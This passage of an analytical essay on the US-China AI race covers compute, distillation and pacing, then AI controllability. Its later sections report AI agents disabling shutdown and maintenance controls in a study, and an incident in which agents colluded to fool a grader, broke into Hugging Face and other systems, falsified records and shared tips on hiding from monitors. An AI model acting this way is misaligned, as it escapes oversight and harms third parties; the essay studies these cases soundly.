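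Attempts to stop the copying provide some evidence of how much it matters. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data collected by 90 to 99 per cent. In November 2026 Z.ai missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new safeguards were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The delay is what one would expect if copying mattered a good deal, though a single delay explained by one anonymous source proves little.

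The safeguards may not last. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Anthropic's Claude through overseas proxies. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software still sees which files it edits and which tests it runs. Chinese companies can train their own models on those actions.

### Why a slower leader also slows its followers

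The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who slows when the boat does and can't overtake it. Some heads of Chinese AI companies have a similar worry. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff that the company would not distil American models, because the method would let it keep closing the gap without ever getting ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a 2024 warning from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that without more original work "China will forever be a follower."

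ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to two kinds of slowdown. The first restricts what companies may use, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would then lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute would set the country back less than one might expect.

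The Institute for Progress figures make it possible to work an illustrative example. Halving American compute removes one of the four doublings, so the advantage from compute falls by about 3.25 months. What happens to the actual lead depends on how copying responds. The table shows two possibilities, with all leads in months:

| American compute | Ratio to China | Lead with no copying | Lead if copying recovers half the gap | Lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months |
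|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 to 1 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Cut by half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| Cut by three-quarters | 4 to 1 | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |

Copying probably recovers less as the gap narrows, because a company close behind has less left to learn from the leader. If so, the United States could halve its compute and keep most of its lead. Under the more pessimistic assumption, the same cut would leave it with half its lead, and a cut of three-quarters would leave it level with China. These results are only as reliable as the 13-month and 6.5-month figures used to calculate them, but they suggest that a moderate limit on compute would leave the United States ahead.

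ChinaTalk's second kind of slowdown lets companies keep building but makes them test new models for longer before release. Suppose drafting is worth six months of progress to China and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months. Chinese companies then have to learn from models that are six months older, and the true gap stays about the same or even widens. But the public gap would shrink, so anyone who measured the lead by release dates, as Epoch AI does, would see China catching up even though American companies were holding their lead. To avoid panicking, a government would need to know what unreleased models the companies had.

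Delays also have commercial costs. La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* argues that the effects of a six-month delay compound, because rivals gain users, data and revenue, which give them the money to build the next model. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that it would necessarily go to China. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so even a modest shift of customers would matter more to them than to the Americans.

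A more awkward problem for the argument about followers is that American companies are trying to stop the copying that ties China's pace to their own. If they succeed, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, which leaves more time for safety work, but a slower American frontier would no longer slow Chinese companies much. Advocates of pacing therefore face a trade-off between a longer lead and a follower that slows down with the leader.

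### How much research speed would pacing cost?

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, looks at research speed instead of months of lead. It considers a cap on the compute that companies spend on research, while they continue to sell and use AI as before. Parrack puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about 9 to 1 nationally, 16 to 1 between the two countries' leading companies, and about 3.5 to 1 between one leading American company and a Chinese counterpart.

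More compute lets a company run more experiments and more automated researchers at once, but research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed when both companies have equally capable models, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. By that rule, for example, a company with 3.5 times the research compute of its Chinese counterpart could halve it, leaving 1.75 times as much, and still work about 1.3 times as fast. It could give up about 70 per cent before its speed fell to the Chinese level.

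This is more optimistic than the Institute for Progress's estimate, in which extra compute gives a fixed lead. If extra compute made progress faster, the American lead should have grown every year. Epoch AI's record since 2023 shows no such growth, so either the speed advantage has been small or copying has cancelled it. Parrack answers that compute speeds up progress more efficiently as AI takes over more of the research, which is plausible but can't yet be tested against past data.

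Parrack gives two more reasons to think that the drawbacks of pacing are tolerable. By the autumn of 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back weeks or months, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. Even if Chinese models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. The second reason fails if the Chinese models are better, because having more models doesn't always make up for their being less capable.

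The safety laws that American states have passed cost far less than pacing would. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander examined California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require companies to publish safety policies and test their models for dangerous abilities. He guessed that the tests might cost $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay brought the total nearer to 1 per cent. Later requirements, such as outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1 per cent.

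Alexander calculates that at 2 per cent, an American advantage of 10 to 1 in the size of training runs becomes about 9.8 to 1. At 3.25 months per doubling, that is a delay of about three days. David Sacks has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Even if he is right, a three-day delay is hard to present as a threat. Alexander's estimate is an insider's rule of thumb, but even if it were ten times too low, the delay would be only about a month.

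Alexander is more worried about laws that burden the businesses and public bodies that use AI, because China hopes to win by using AI in factories, drones and public services. His example is a 2024 Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. Such a law could slow adoption in the United States without affecting the training of frontier models.

### What if China gets more chips?

Every estimate so far assumes that China remains short of compute. According to 80,000 Hours, about two-thirds of China's AI compute will come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, get others through smugglers and rent the rest in foreign data centres. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another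 fifth.

The United States began to restrict Chinese companies' renting of overseas compute in November 2026. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that supply them with large amounts of advanced compute. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that, under guidance from 1 December, some operators already supplying this compute must obtain permission by 17 February 2027. Officials will decide case by case. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

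If the United States closed off both renting and smuggling, China would lose about 45 per cent of its compute. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would set it back about 2.8 months. This is again only an illustration, but it suggests that strict enforcement could offset most of the delay from halving American compute.

Enforcement is the weak point of export controls. City Journal reports that the Commerce Department bureau in charge has only 12 export control officers abroad, two of whom cover China. Middlemen might lease compute in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and traders reportedly hold large stocks of Nvidia's H200 chips in Hong Kong. But government pressure can work. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

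A future administration could also relax the rules. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200 to China, although Beijing told its companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress projection that unrestricted sales of a still better chip could shrink the American advantage to about 2:1. A drop from 16:1 to 2:1 would remove three doublings, or nearly ten months of lead, which is three times the loss from halving American compute. Anyone who opposes safety rules because they could shorten the lead by a few months therefore has a much stronger reason to oppose chip sales.

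Chinese chips are improving as well. Epoch AI found that Huawei's 910B, from 2022, had a third of the processing power of Nvidia's H100 at a third of the price. But Chinese firms struggle to make enough chips and enough fast memory to go with them. South Korean firms began shipping one type of this memory in 2022, but only a fifth of what the Chinese memory maker CXMT produces of that type is usable. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs near the level of the leading Western developers. Epoch AI thinks the gap in models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about the longer run.

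China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which people often cite as a reason to expect it to win. Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but can't replace the chips it lacks. A brief American slowdown would not change that, but one that lasted into the 2030s, when Alexander expects China to have solved its chip shortage, would give China time to put the electricity to use.

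### What if China pools its compute?

A country with less compute overall could still build the best model if it concentrated enough of it in one place. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. According to the paper, China already had enough chips to match the scale of the leading American training runs, which then used about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace as American companies moved to clusters of 300,000 to 500,000.

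In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, China begins to pool its compute in 2026 and soon puts 10 per cent of the world's total into one national project. The leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent, so it still has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute. At 3.25 months per doubling, that is a lead of only two or three months, and a cap that halved the American company's compute would eliminate it.

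The AI Futures Project deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions, including poor enforcement of chip controls and almost no pooling of compute in the United States. By Parrack's ratio, the United States has nine times as much compute as China, so if China put half of its compute into research, the United States could match it with about an eighteenth of its own. CSIS also expects China's lack of compute to become a bigger problem, because a single frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. Still, a rule that capped each American company's compute separately would be risky if China had a single national project. A government could reduce the risk by making the cap depend on what China was doing.

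### What if AI improves itself?

Epoch AI thinks that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, as Aschenbrenner expects, this could favour whoever has more compute, because they can run more copies of the best models as researchers. Chinese researchers have also suggested that AI self-improvement may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will not have.

But some proposals would forbid American companies to use AI to automate AI research, which could hand that advantage to China. If American research continued at its normal speed while automation made a Chinese company's research three times as fast, the Chinese company would close a six-month gap in three months and then pull ahead. This is more worrying because AI research is mostly software work and, according to ChinaTalk's own evidence, China has copied the most, and come closest to the American level,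 in models that write software by themselves.

The China trap argument is stronger against limits on automated research than against ordinary safety rules. It depends on Chinese companies reaching the point where AI greatly speeds up research and having enough compute to take advantage of it. A limit on automated research would therefore need good information about Chinese progress and a way to lift the limit quickly.

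### Slowing down is different from stopping

A country that trails in AI has less to learn from a leader that slows down, but it can eventually catch up if the leader stops, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a country with a sixteenth of America's compute could match the best American models in eight to twelve months if American progress stopped. The higher rate depends on a subjective weighting of different capability levels, but even at the lower rate the country would catch up in a year.

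Copying would no longer help China once it caught up, so it would have to move ahead using its own ideas and its smaller supply of chips. That would be slower, and Zhang and Liang both doubt that companies used to imitation would do it well. But it would be possible, and with the United States at a standstill, even slow progress would put China in front. Premise 3 is therefore a weak argument against safety rules and moderate pacing, but a strong one against a unilateral pause of a year or more.

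Between these cases, the decision depends on how much of its lead a government is willing to give up. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Those who wanted stricter chip controls said that a bigger lead would make slowing down more comfortable, but the policies Qian examined implied that the lead should be as large as possible.

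## How does an AGI differ from a nuclear weapon or a stealth fighter?

A lead in AGI is worth having only if the country that builds the system can direct it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner treats superintelligence as something a state would wield, calling it the "most powerful weapon" humanity will ever have developed. Critics think a weapon is the wrong model. Nuclear warheads and stealth fighters are passive weapons, which have no goals of their own. Whoever holds them decides whom to attack, and they do harm only when someone uses them or has an accident with them.

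An AGI would be closer to an autonomous optimizer, a system that chooses its own actions, including ones nobody ordered, to bring about some outcome. Owning the computers it runs on would not be enough to control it. Its owner would also need to have given it the right goals and be able to correct it if those goals turned out to be wrong. Otherwise, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), AGI would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it".

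The line between an AGI and a weapon is not perfectly sharp. A heat-seeking missile steers itself and can follow the wrong aircraft. Max Tegmark, an AI safety researcher at MIT, uses this example in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* to answer people who say that machines can't have goals. Someone fleeing from such a missile does not care whether it has goals in the human sense. The same reply applies to Andreessen's claim that AI is harmless because it is "not alive". The argument needs only a modest definition of a goal, such as the one in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), under which a system is planning towards a goal if it consistently selects actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. A missile chases one target for a few seconds, whereas an AGI could work towards an outcome for months, using most of the methods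 that people use.

### How training could produce the wrong goal

Training rewards a model's behaviour and keeps whatever inner workings produce it. Ngo and colleagues describe how this could go wrong in a model trained first on large amounts of text and then on human ratings of its work.

The ratings measure what looks good to the raters. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding it, and the raters rewarded this. Penalising such a trick does not necessarily solve the problem, because training still favours anything the raters approve of, including tricks they have not noticed.

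A model can also behave correctly throughout training for the wrong reason. Ngo and colleagues describe a game that rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so it was always useful to pick up another key. An agent with the goal of collecting keys would have acted the same as one with the goal of opening boxes. When the researchers supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it could no longer use. It was competently pursuing a goal its designers had not intended. Making such a system better at predicting the consequences of its actions would only help it collect more keys.

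Testing should catch some of these errors, but a capable model, unlike a stealth fighter, may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Rendall and colleagues report that the leading models can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

The claw and keys examples come from very simple systems. They show that training can produce an unintended goal, but not how likely this is in an AGI or how harmful the goal would be.

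### Why many different goals might lead to resistance

In a talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument that most wrong goals are dangerous. He imagined a powerful robot that cares only about playing chess. Unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would not need to hate anyone to do this. A robot that is switched off cannot play chess, so, as Omohundro put it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off." *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that losing one copy does less damage to a system's goal if it has others elsewhere.

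The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His first claim is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not share human values. His second claim, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims, such as survival, better technology and more resources, help with almost any final goal. Even a modest goal may not limit what the system does. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking did not require it to give up anything it cared about.

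Survival is useful for many different goals. Suppose that an agent could bring about any one of nine outcomes if it stayed on, and that switching it off would lead to a tenth. If nobody knows anything about its goal, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, so there is a nine in ten chance that it would rather stay on. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind, which suggest that keeping options open is useful for most possible goals.

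But developers put a lot of work into training models to be helpful and to accept correction, rather than choosing their goals at random, so the nine-in-ten figure is weak evidence about the systems they build. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found that the theory often makes no prediction, because it is not always possible to tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing something about its goals. The theory predicts more about an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This exception matters for the China trap argument because a system able to give one country a decisive advantage over all others might well have such a chance.

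The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the usefulness of power does not show that an AI would seize it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) compares power to money. Nearly everyone has a use for money, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would disempower humanity to get it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the argument from self-preservation needs substantial extra assumptions to show that shutdown would be catastrophically difficult. These objections are sound as criticisms of the theory. Omohundro's reasoning applies to an agent with one overriding goal, and whether training will produce such agents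 is an empirical question.

### When the goal and the orders come apart

Suppose a government agency installs an AI agent to defend its computer network and tells it to keep the network running. On ordinary days the agent repairs software flaws, blocks intruders and restarts failed servers. It would do all this whether its goal were to carry out the engineers' wishes or to maximise the network's uptime, so the engineers could not tell from months of excellent service which goal it had.

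Then the engineers decide to take the network offline, because they suspect that spies have hidden software on it, and to replace the agent with a newer one. An agent that wanted to carry out their wishes would help, but one that wanted only to maximise running time would treat the order as another threat to the network. It might also, without being ordered to, give itself wider access, put copies of itself on other networks in case an attacker disabled it, or break into the computers of suspected attackers, since each of these steps could keep the network running for longer.

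Some invented numbers illustrate the conflict. Suppose the agent cares only about how many of the next 100 days the network runs. If it accepts the shutdown, it expects 90 days. If it secretly disables the shutdown controls, it expects 99 days if it isn't caught, but only 80 if the engineers catch it, because of the disruption. When the chance of being caught is *p*, resisting gives an expected 99 − 19*p* days, which is more than 90 whenever *p* is below about 47 per cent.

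The engineers could change the result by watching the agent more closely, but this works only while it expects them to catch it about half the time, and a more capable agent would be harder to catch. They could also train the agent to care about obeying them. If it disliked disobedience as much as losing ten days of running time, it would accept the shutdown even when nobody was watching. Thorstad has this kind of competing value in mind, and much of the purpose of alignment research is to give an AI such a value reliably.

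Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten AI models in situations of this type. They gave each model seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, the model had to keep releasing new software during maintenance, and could do so by overriding the maintenance controls. In another, it had to save a training run before a cost limit ended it, and could do so by disabling the shutdown controls.

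The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. They took it much more often when they needed it. With the official route open and the shortcut forbidden, they took it in 4 of 210 runs, but when the researchers blocked the official route, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. Two of Google's Gemini models each took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of their runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

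These results support the claim that an AI agent sometimes puts finishing its task above following its instructions. They are much weaker evidence that agents would behave like Omohundro's chess robot. In 74 of the 83 cases that the researchers could confirm from the records, the model tried the official procedure first, and they found no sign of coherent planning against the user. One task left models 500 credits short of the budget they needed. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, took the credits from another team, a transfer that required the finance department's approval. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

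### How good are the analogies?

People compare AGI with several dangerous things, including weapons, diseases and disloyal soldiers. The comparisons give different answers to the questions that matter most for control:

| | Who chooses the target? | Can its owner confine the harm to the enemy? | Can its owner switch it off? | Can it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | The owner | Only partly, because fallout spreads | Yes, until launch | No |
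| Stealth fighter | The owner and the pilot | Mostly | Yes; the pilot can turn back | No |
| Contagious biological agent | Nobody, once it is loose | No | No; medicine and quarantine can only slow it | Yes, inside living hosts |
| Hired foreign army | The employer, as long as the soldiers obey | Only while it stays loyal | Only if it agrees to disband | No, but it can recruit |
| AGI | The system, guided by what it has learned | Only if its goals and limits are right | Yes, if it does not resist and has no copies elsewhere | Yes, if it can get its own files and enough chips |

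Nuclear weapons can harm the country that owns them. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with about two and a half times the expected force, and its fallout reached American servicemen, Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, which did not detonate. Engineers responded to such accidents by adding better locks and safety devices. Unlike a bomb, an AGI might look for ways around its safeguards. A government can also benefit from a nuclear weapon without using it, because the weapon deters enemies while it sits in its silo. AGI produces most of its benefits only while running, so its owner cannot get them without taking the risk of running it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that nuclear weapons helped to prevent war by making it irrational, and that AGI has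 no similar safeguard.

The contrast with AGI is clearest for a stealth fighter, which has a human pilot and does one job. The contrast will weaken as air forces hand more decisions to software, but even an autonomous fighter, with limited fuel and missiles, would be much easier to contain than a general system with internet access.

A contagious disease is a better comparison for harm that spreads beyond its target, but it exaggerates how easily an AI could escape. A virus needs only a host, while a very large AI model needs many specialised chips, whose owners may notice it and cut the power. But a disease can't plan, and Rendall and colleagues worry that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it switched on. It might even send its code to a foreign government with instructions for using it and a promise of world domination. Another difference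 is that almost every state would have uses for AGI, while few have any good use for an epidemic.

Hired soldiers are the only other entry in the table who can understand their orders and decide to disobey. After Carthage lost its first war with Rome, it failed to pay its foreign soldiers in full, and they rebelled and nearly destroyed it. Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that in an AI race "the winner may be advanced AI itself." *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the race to rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates, hoping for treasure, without knowing whether the horses contain enemy agents. A city has little reason to bring in the biggest horse just because other cities are bringing in theirs.

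Soldiers are easier to understand than an AGI would be, because they want pay, food and safety. They also cannot double their numbers overnight. But unlike Carthage with its soldiers, developers can run an AI through thousands of tests, examine its inner workings and retrain it before they give it any power.

### Could developers build tools instead?

One reply to the critics is that nobody has to build an autonomous optimizer. Software that predicts the shapes of proteins or drives a car can be extremely useful without pursuing any broad goal. Aguirre and Tegmark agree, and would like governments to encourage such "tool AI" in place of AGI. Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Developers could build systems with one or two of these properties to a high degree, as long as they did not combine all three.

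Critics doubt that developers in a race would settle for tools. Companies want AI that can replace workers, and a system that needs constant supervision saves less labour. Tarsney points out that a language model is not much of an agent by itself, but that programmers can put it inside a larger system that makes plans and carries them out. The agency could use a tool that recommended repairs to its network and waited for an engineer to approve them. But if attacks by other AI systems unfolded within seconds, the agency would be under pressure to let the tool make repairs without approval.

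Tegmark defines tool AI as AI "that we can control", so the difficulty is finding out which systems qualify. *The Hopium Wars* proposes that developers prove a system is controllable before they release it, with estimates of the chance of failure like those that regulators require for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Nobody can yet produce such an estimate for a general AI agent.

If tools were enough, the control part of premise 4 would be much easier to defend, because a tool belongs to its owner the way a fighter does. But the United States would then have less reason to race to AGI, since it could get much of what it wanted from systems short of AGI.

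### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. They expect it to spread through the economy over decades and think people can keep control of it with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. In their view, intelligence gives a system no power unless people also give it the access it needs to act.

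Erin Dumbacher, who studies nuclear security at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a similar case in *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025). Dumbacher classes AGI as an information technology, like radio or computer networks. It can have a military effect only through something physical, such as a pipeline, a water plant or a fighter jet. Dumbacher finds the comparison with nuclear weapons misleading because AGI is less like a weapon than people assume, whereas Aguirre and Tegmark object to it because AGI would be harder to control than a weapon.

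The point about access is important, and governments can act on it by keeping AI away from nuclear command systems and limiting which networks it can reach. But much of the physical world is already connected to those networks, so an AI agent with internet access might reach a pipeline even if no general decided to connect the two. AI agents have already entered outside computer systems without being asked to. Dumbacher also warns that military testers will have to deal with AI models that scheme or deliberately do badly on tests, a problem that regulators of the radio spectrum don't have.

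The disagreement is partly about timing. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, engineers will have decades to find and correct its failures. The China trap argument depends on much faster change. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology therefore has good reason to be calm about control, but equally good reason to doubt that the United States must reach AGI first.

### Could alignment turn out to be manageable?

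Old examples of misaligned AI often involve a machine that takes its instructions too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test more drugs. When Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research, it refused, explaining that the purpose was to save lives and prevent suffering. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that agents built on language models are easier to align because they understand what people mean. Thorstad adds that the range of likely errors should narrow as models learn from more varied situations.

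This is good evidence against the literal-minded machine, but weaker evidence about how an AI would act. Bostrom's first claim allows for a system that understands morality perfectly and has no desire to follow it. Tegmark complains that most alignment work has trained models "not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things." In 69 of the 83 confirmed cases in the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the models had opened the relevant rules, or another document that set out the limits, before taking the shortcut. The researchers did not test whether the models understood what they read, but ignorance of the rules seems unlikely to explain most of these cases.

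Experts disagree widely about alignment. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether it will prove hard, while Tegmark considers it highly unlikely that anyone will solve it before AGI arrives. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

If the optimists are right, premise 4 becomes stronger, because a government could expect an AGI to carry out its orders. But the AGI might still not be a weapon. GPT-4o's answer was reassuring because the model put its understanding of right and wrong above the literal instruction. An AGI that did the same might refuse to help launch an unprovoked attack on China or suppress protests at home. A government that wanted an AGI to obey every order would have to remove some of the judgement that makes Thorstad hopeful.

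### How much control is enough?

Control also comes in degrees. Engineers can restrict what an AI agent may access, log what it does, require approval for some actions and keep a second system ready to replace it. Even simple measures can help. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked-route test on the Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They then tried reminding the models of the policy, stating the limit in the instructions, and giving them an approved way to report that they could not proceed. Each measure alone reduced the number to 4 of 18.

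That is a large improvement from very little effort, although the samples are small and 4 in 18 is still far too many for a system in charge of anything important. Two models had perfect records, but no violations in 168 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2 per cent, and a widely used agent could face such choices thousands of times a day.

How acceptable an imperfect record is depends on whether people can repair the damage. A finance department can return credits that an AI took from the wrong team. Rendall and colleagues argue that nobody could correct a superintelligence that resisted correction, just as small children could not control an adult, so people would have to find the fault before the system became that capable. Partial control over today's agents is useful practice for finding such faults in time, but it does not guarantee success.

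Aguirre goes further and calls superhuman general AI "inherently uncontrollable", asking how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. This is too strong. Bostrom notes that if designers managed to give a superintelligence a stable goal, they could predict that it would pursue that goal, even if they could not foresee how. Programmers cannot predict the moves of a chess program that plays far better than they do, but they know it will try to win and they can turn it off. The critics' distinction shows that an AGI's builders would have to find a way to control it, but it doesn't settle whether they can. A country could therefore build AGI first and be unable to control it.

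## Have developers already lost control of AI systems?

No AI developer has reported a system that it could not eventually shut down. But in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had got into outside organisations' computers without permission, and in the worst case OpenAI took more than a week to notice. Although none of these models was an AGI, the incidents are the best evidence available on whether a country that built one first could control it.

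### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of one OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, this model was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to work alone, without internet access, to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code.

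Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced the attack to agents stuck on impossible tasks. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The creators of the test estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks have no solution by the required method. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across traces of other agents on a shared server. They turned the server into a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

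The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes. But they believed an automated grader would read the records of their work and reject any code they had obtained improperly, so they tried to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the group. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records showing how the grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the grader never checked the method, so the agents gained nothing by the attack.

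Some agents noticed that they were going too far. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but added that its goal was a solution. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in.

The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. They then targeted OpenAI itself and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

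Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, described the incident in milder terms. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), he said an agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents "acting offensively without authorization". Both descriptions can be true, and the critics' argument does not require the agents to have acted maliciously.

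The agents' behaviour partly fits the theory that many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might help the group later. But the agents sometimes gave up their own chance of passing the test, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would have protected itself above all.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had no access to the main model. They had so many records that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model in the attack, to read them. They warned that it might have made mistakes they missed, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI says that the prototype learned increasingly elaborate ways to cheat during training, and that the training rewarded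 them.

### What else OpenAI's agents had been doing

Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, found that agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to a German software wiki, where they shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Fortune reported that when the wiki's moderators began to delete the pages in June, one agent told the others how to continue from a backup page.

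On the wiki, agents were trying to get around people, which conflicts with one of the more reassuring findings about the July attack. About 7 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied had falsified parts of their own records, but only in small trials. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to tamper with records, the reason they gave was to fool the automated grader, not people.

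Some of the agents had ordinary tasks unrelated to hacking. Fortune reported that agents exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Others requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, exposing a user's access key in a public log. Dangerous tests can't be the whole explanation if the same thing happens when an agent is looking up statistics.

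By 1 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for more, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Not all of these cases were break-ins. OpenAI said that in some, its models had used internet access in unintended ways or had not had the ideal restrictions. Among the more serious cases, Parrack lists those involving a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a New South Wales parks app. OpenAI still considered the attack on Hugging Face the most severe incident it had found.

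The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI.

### One testing error, several companies

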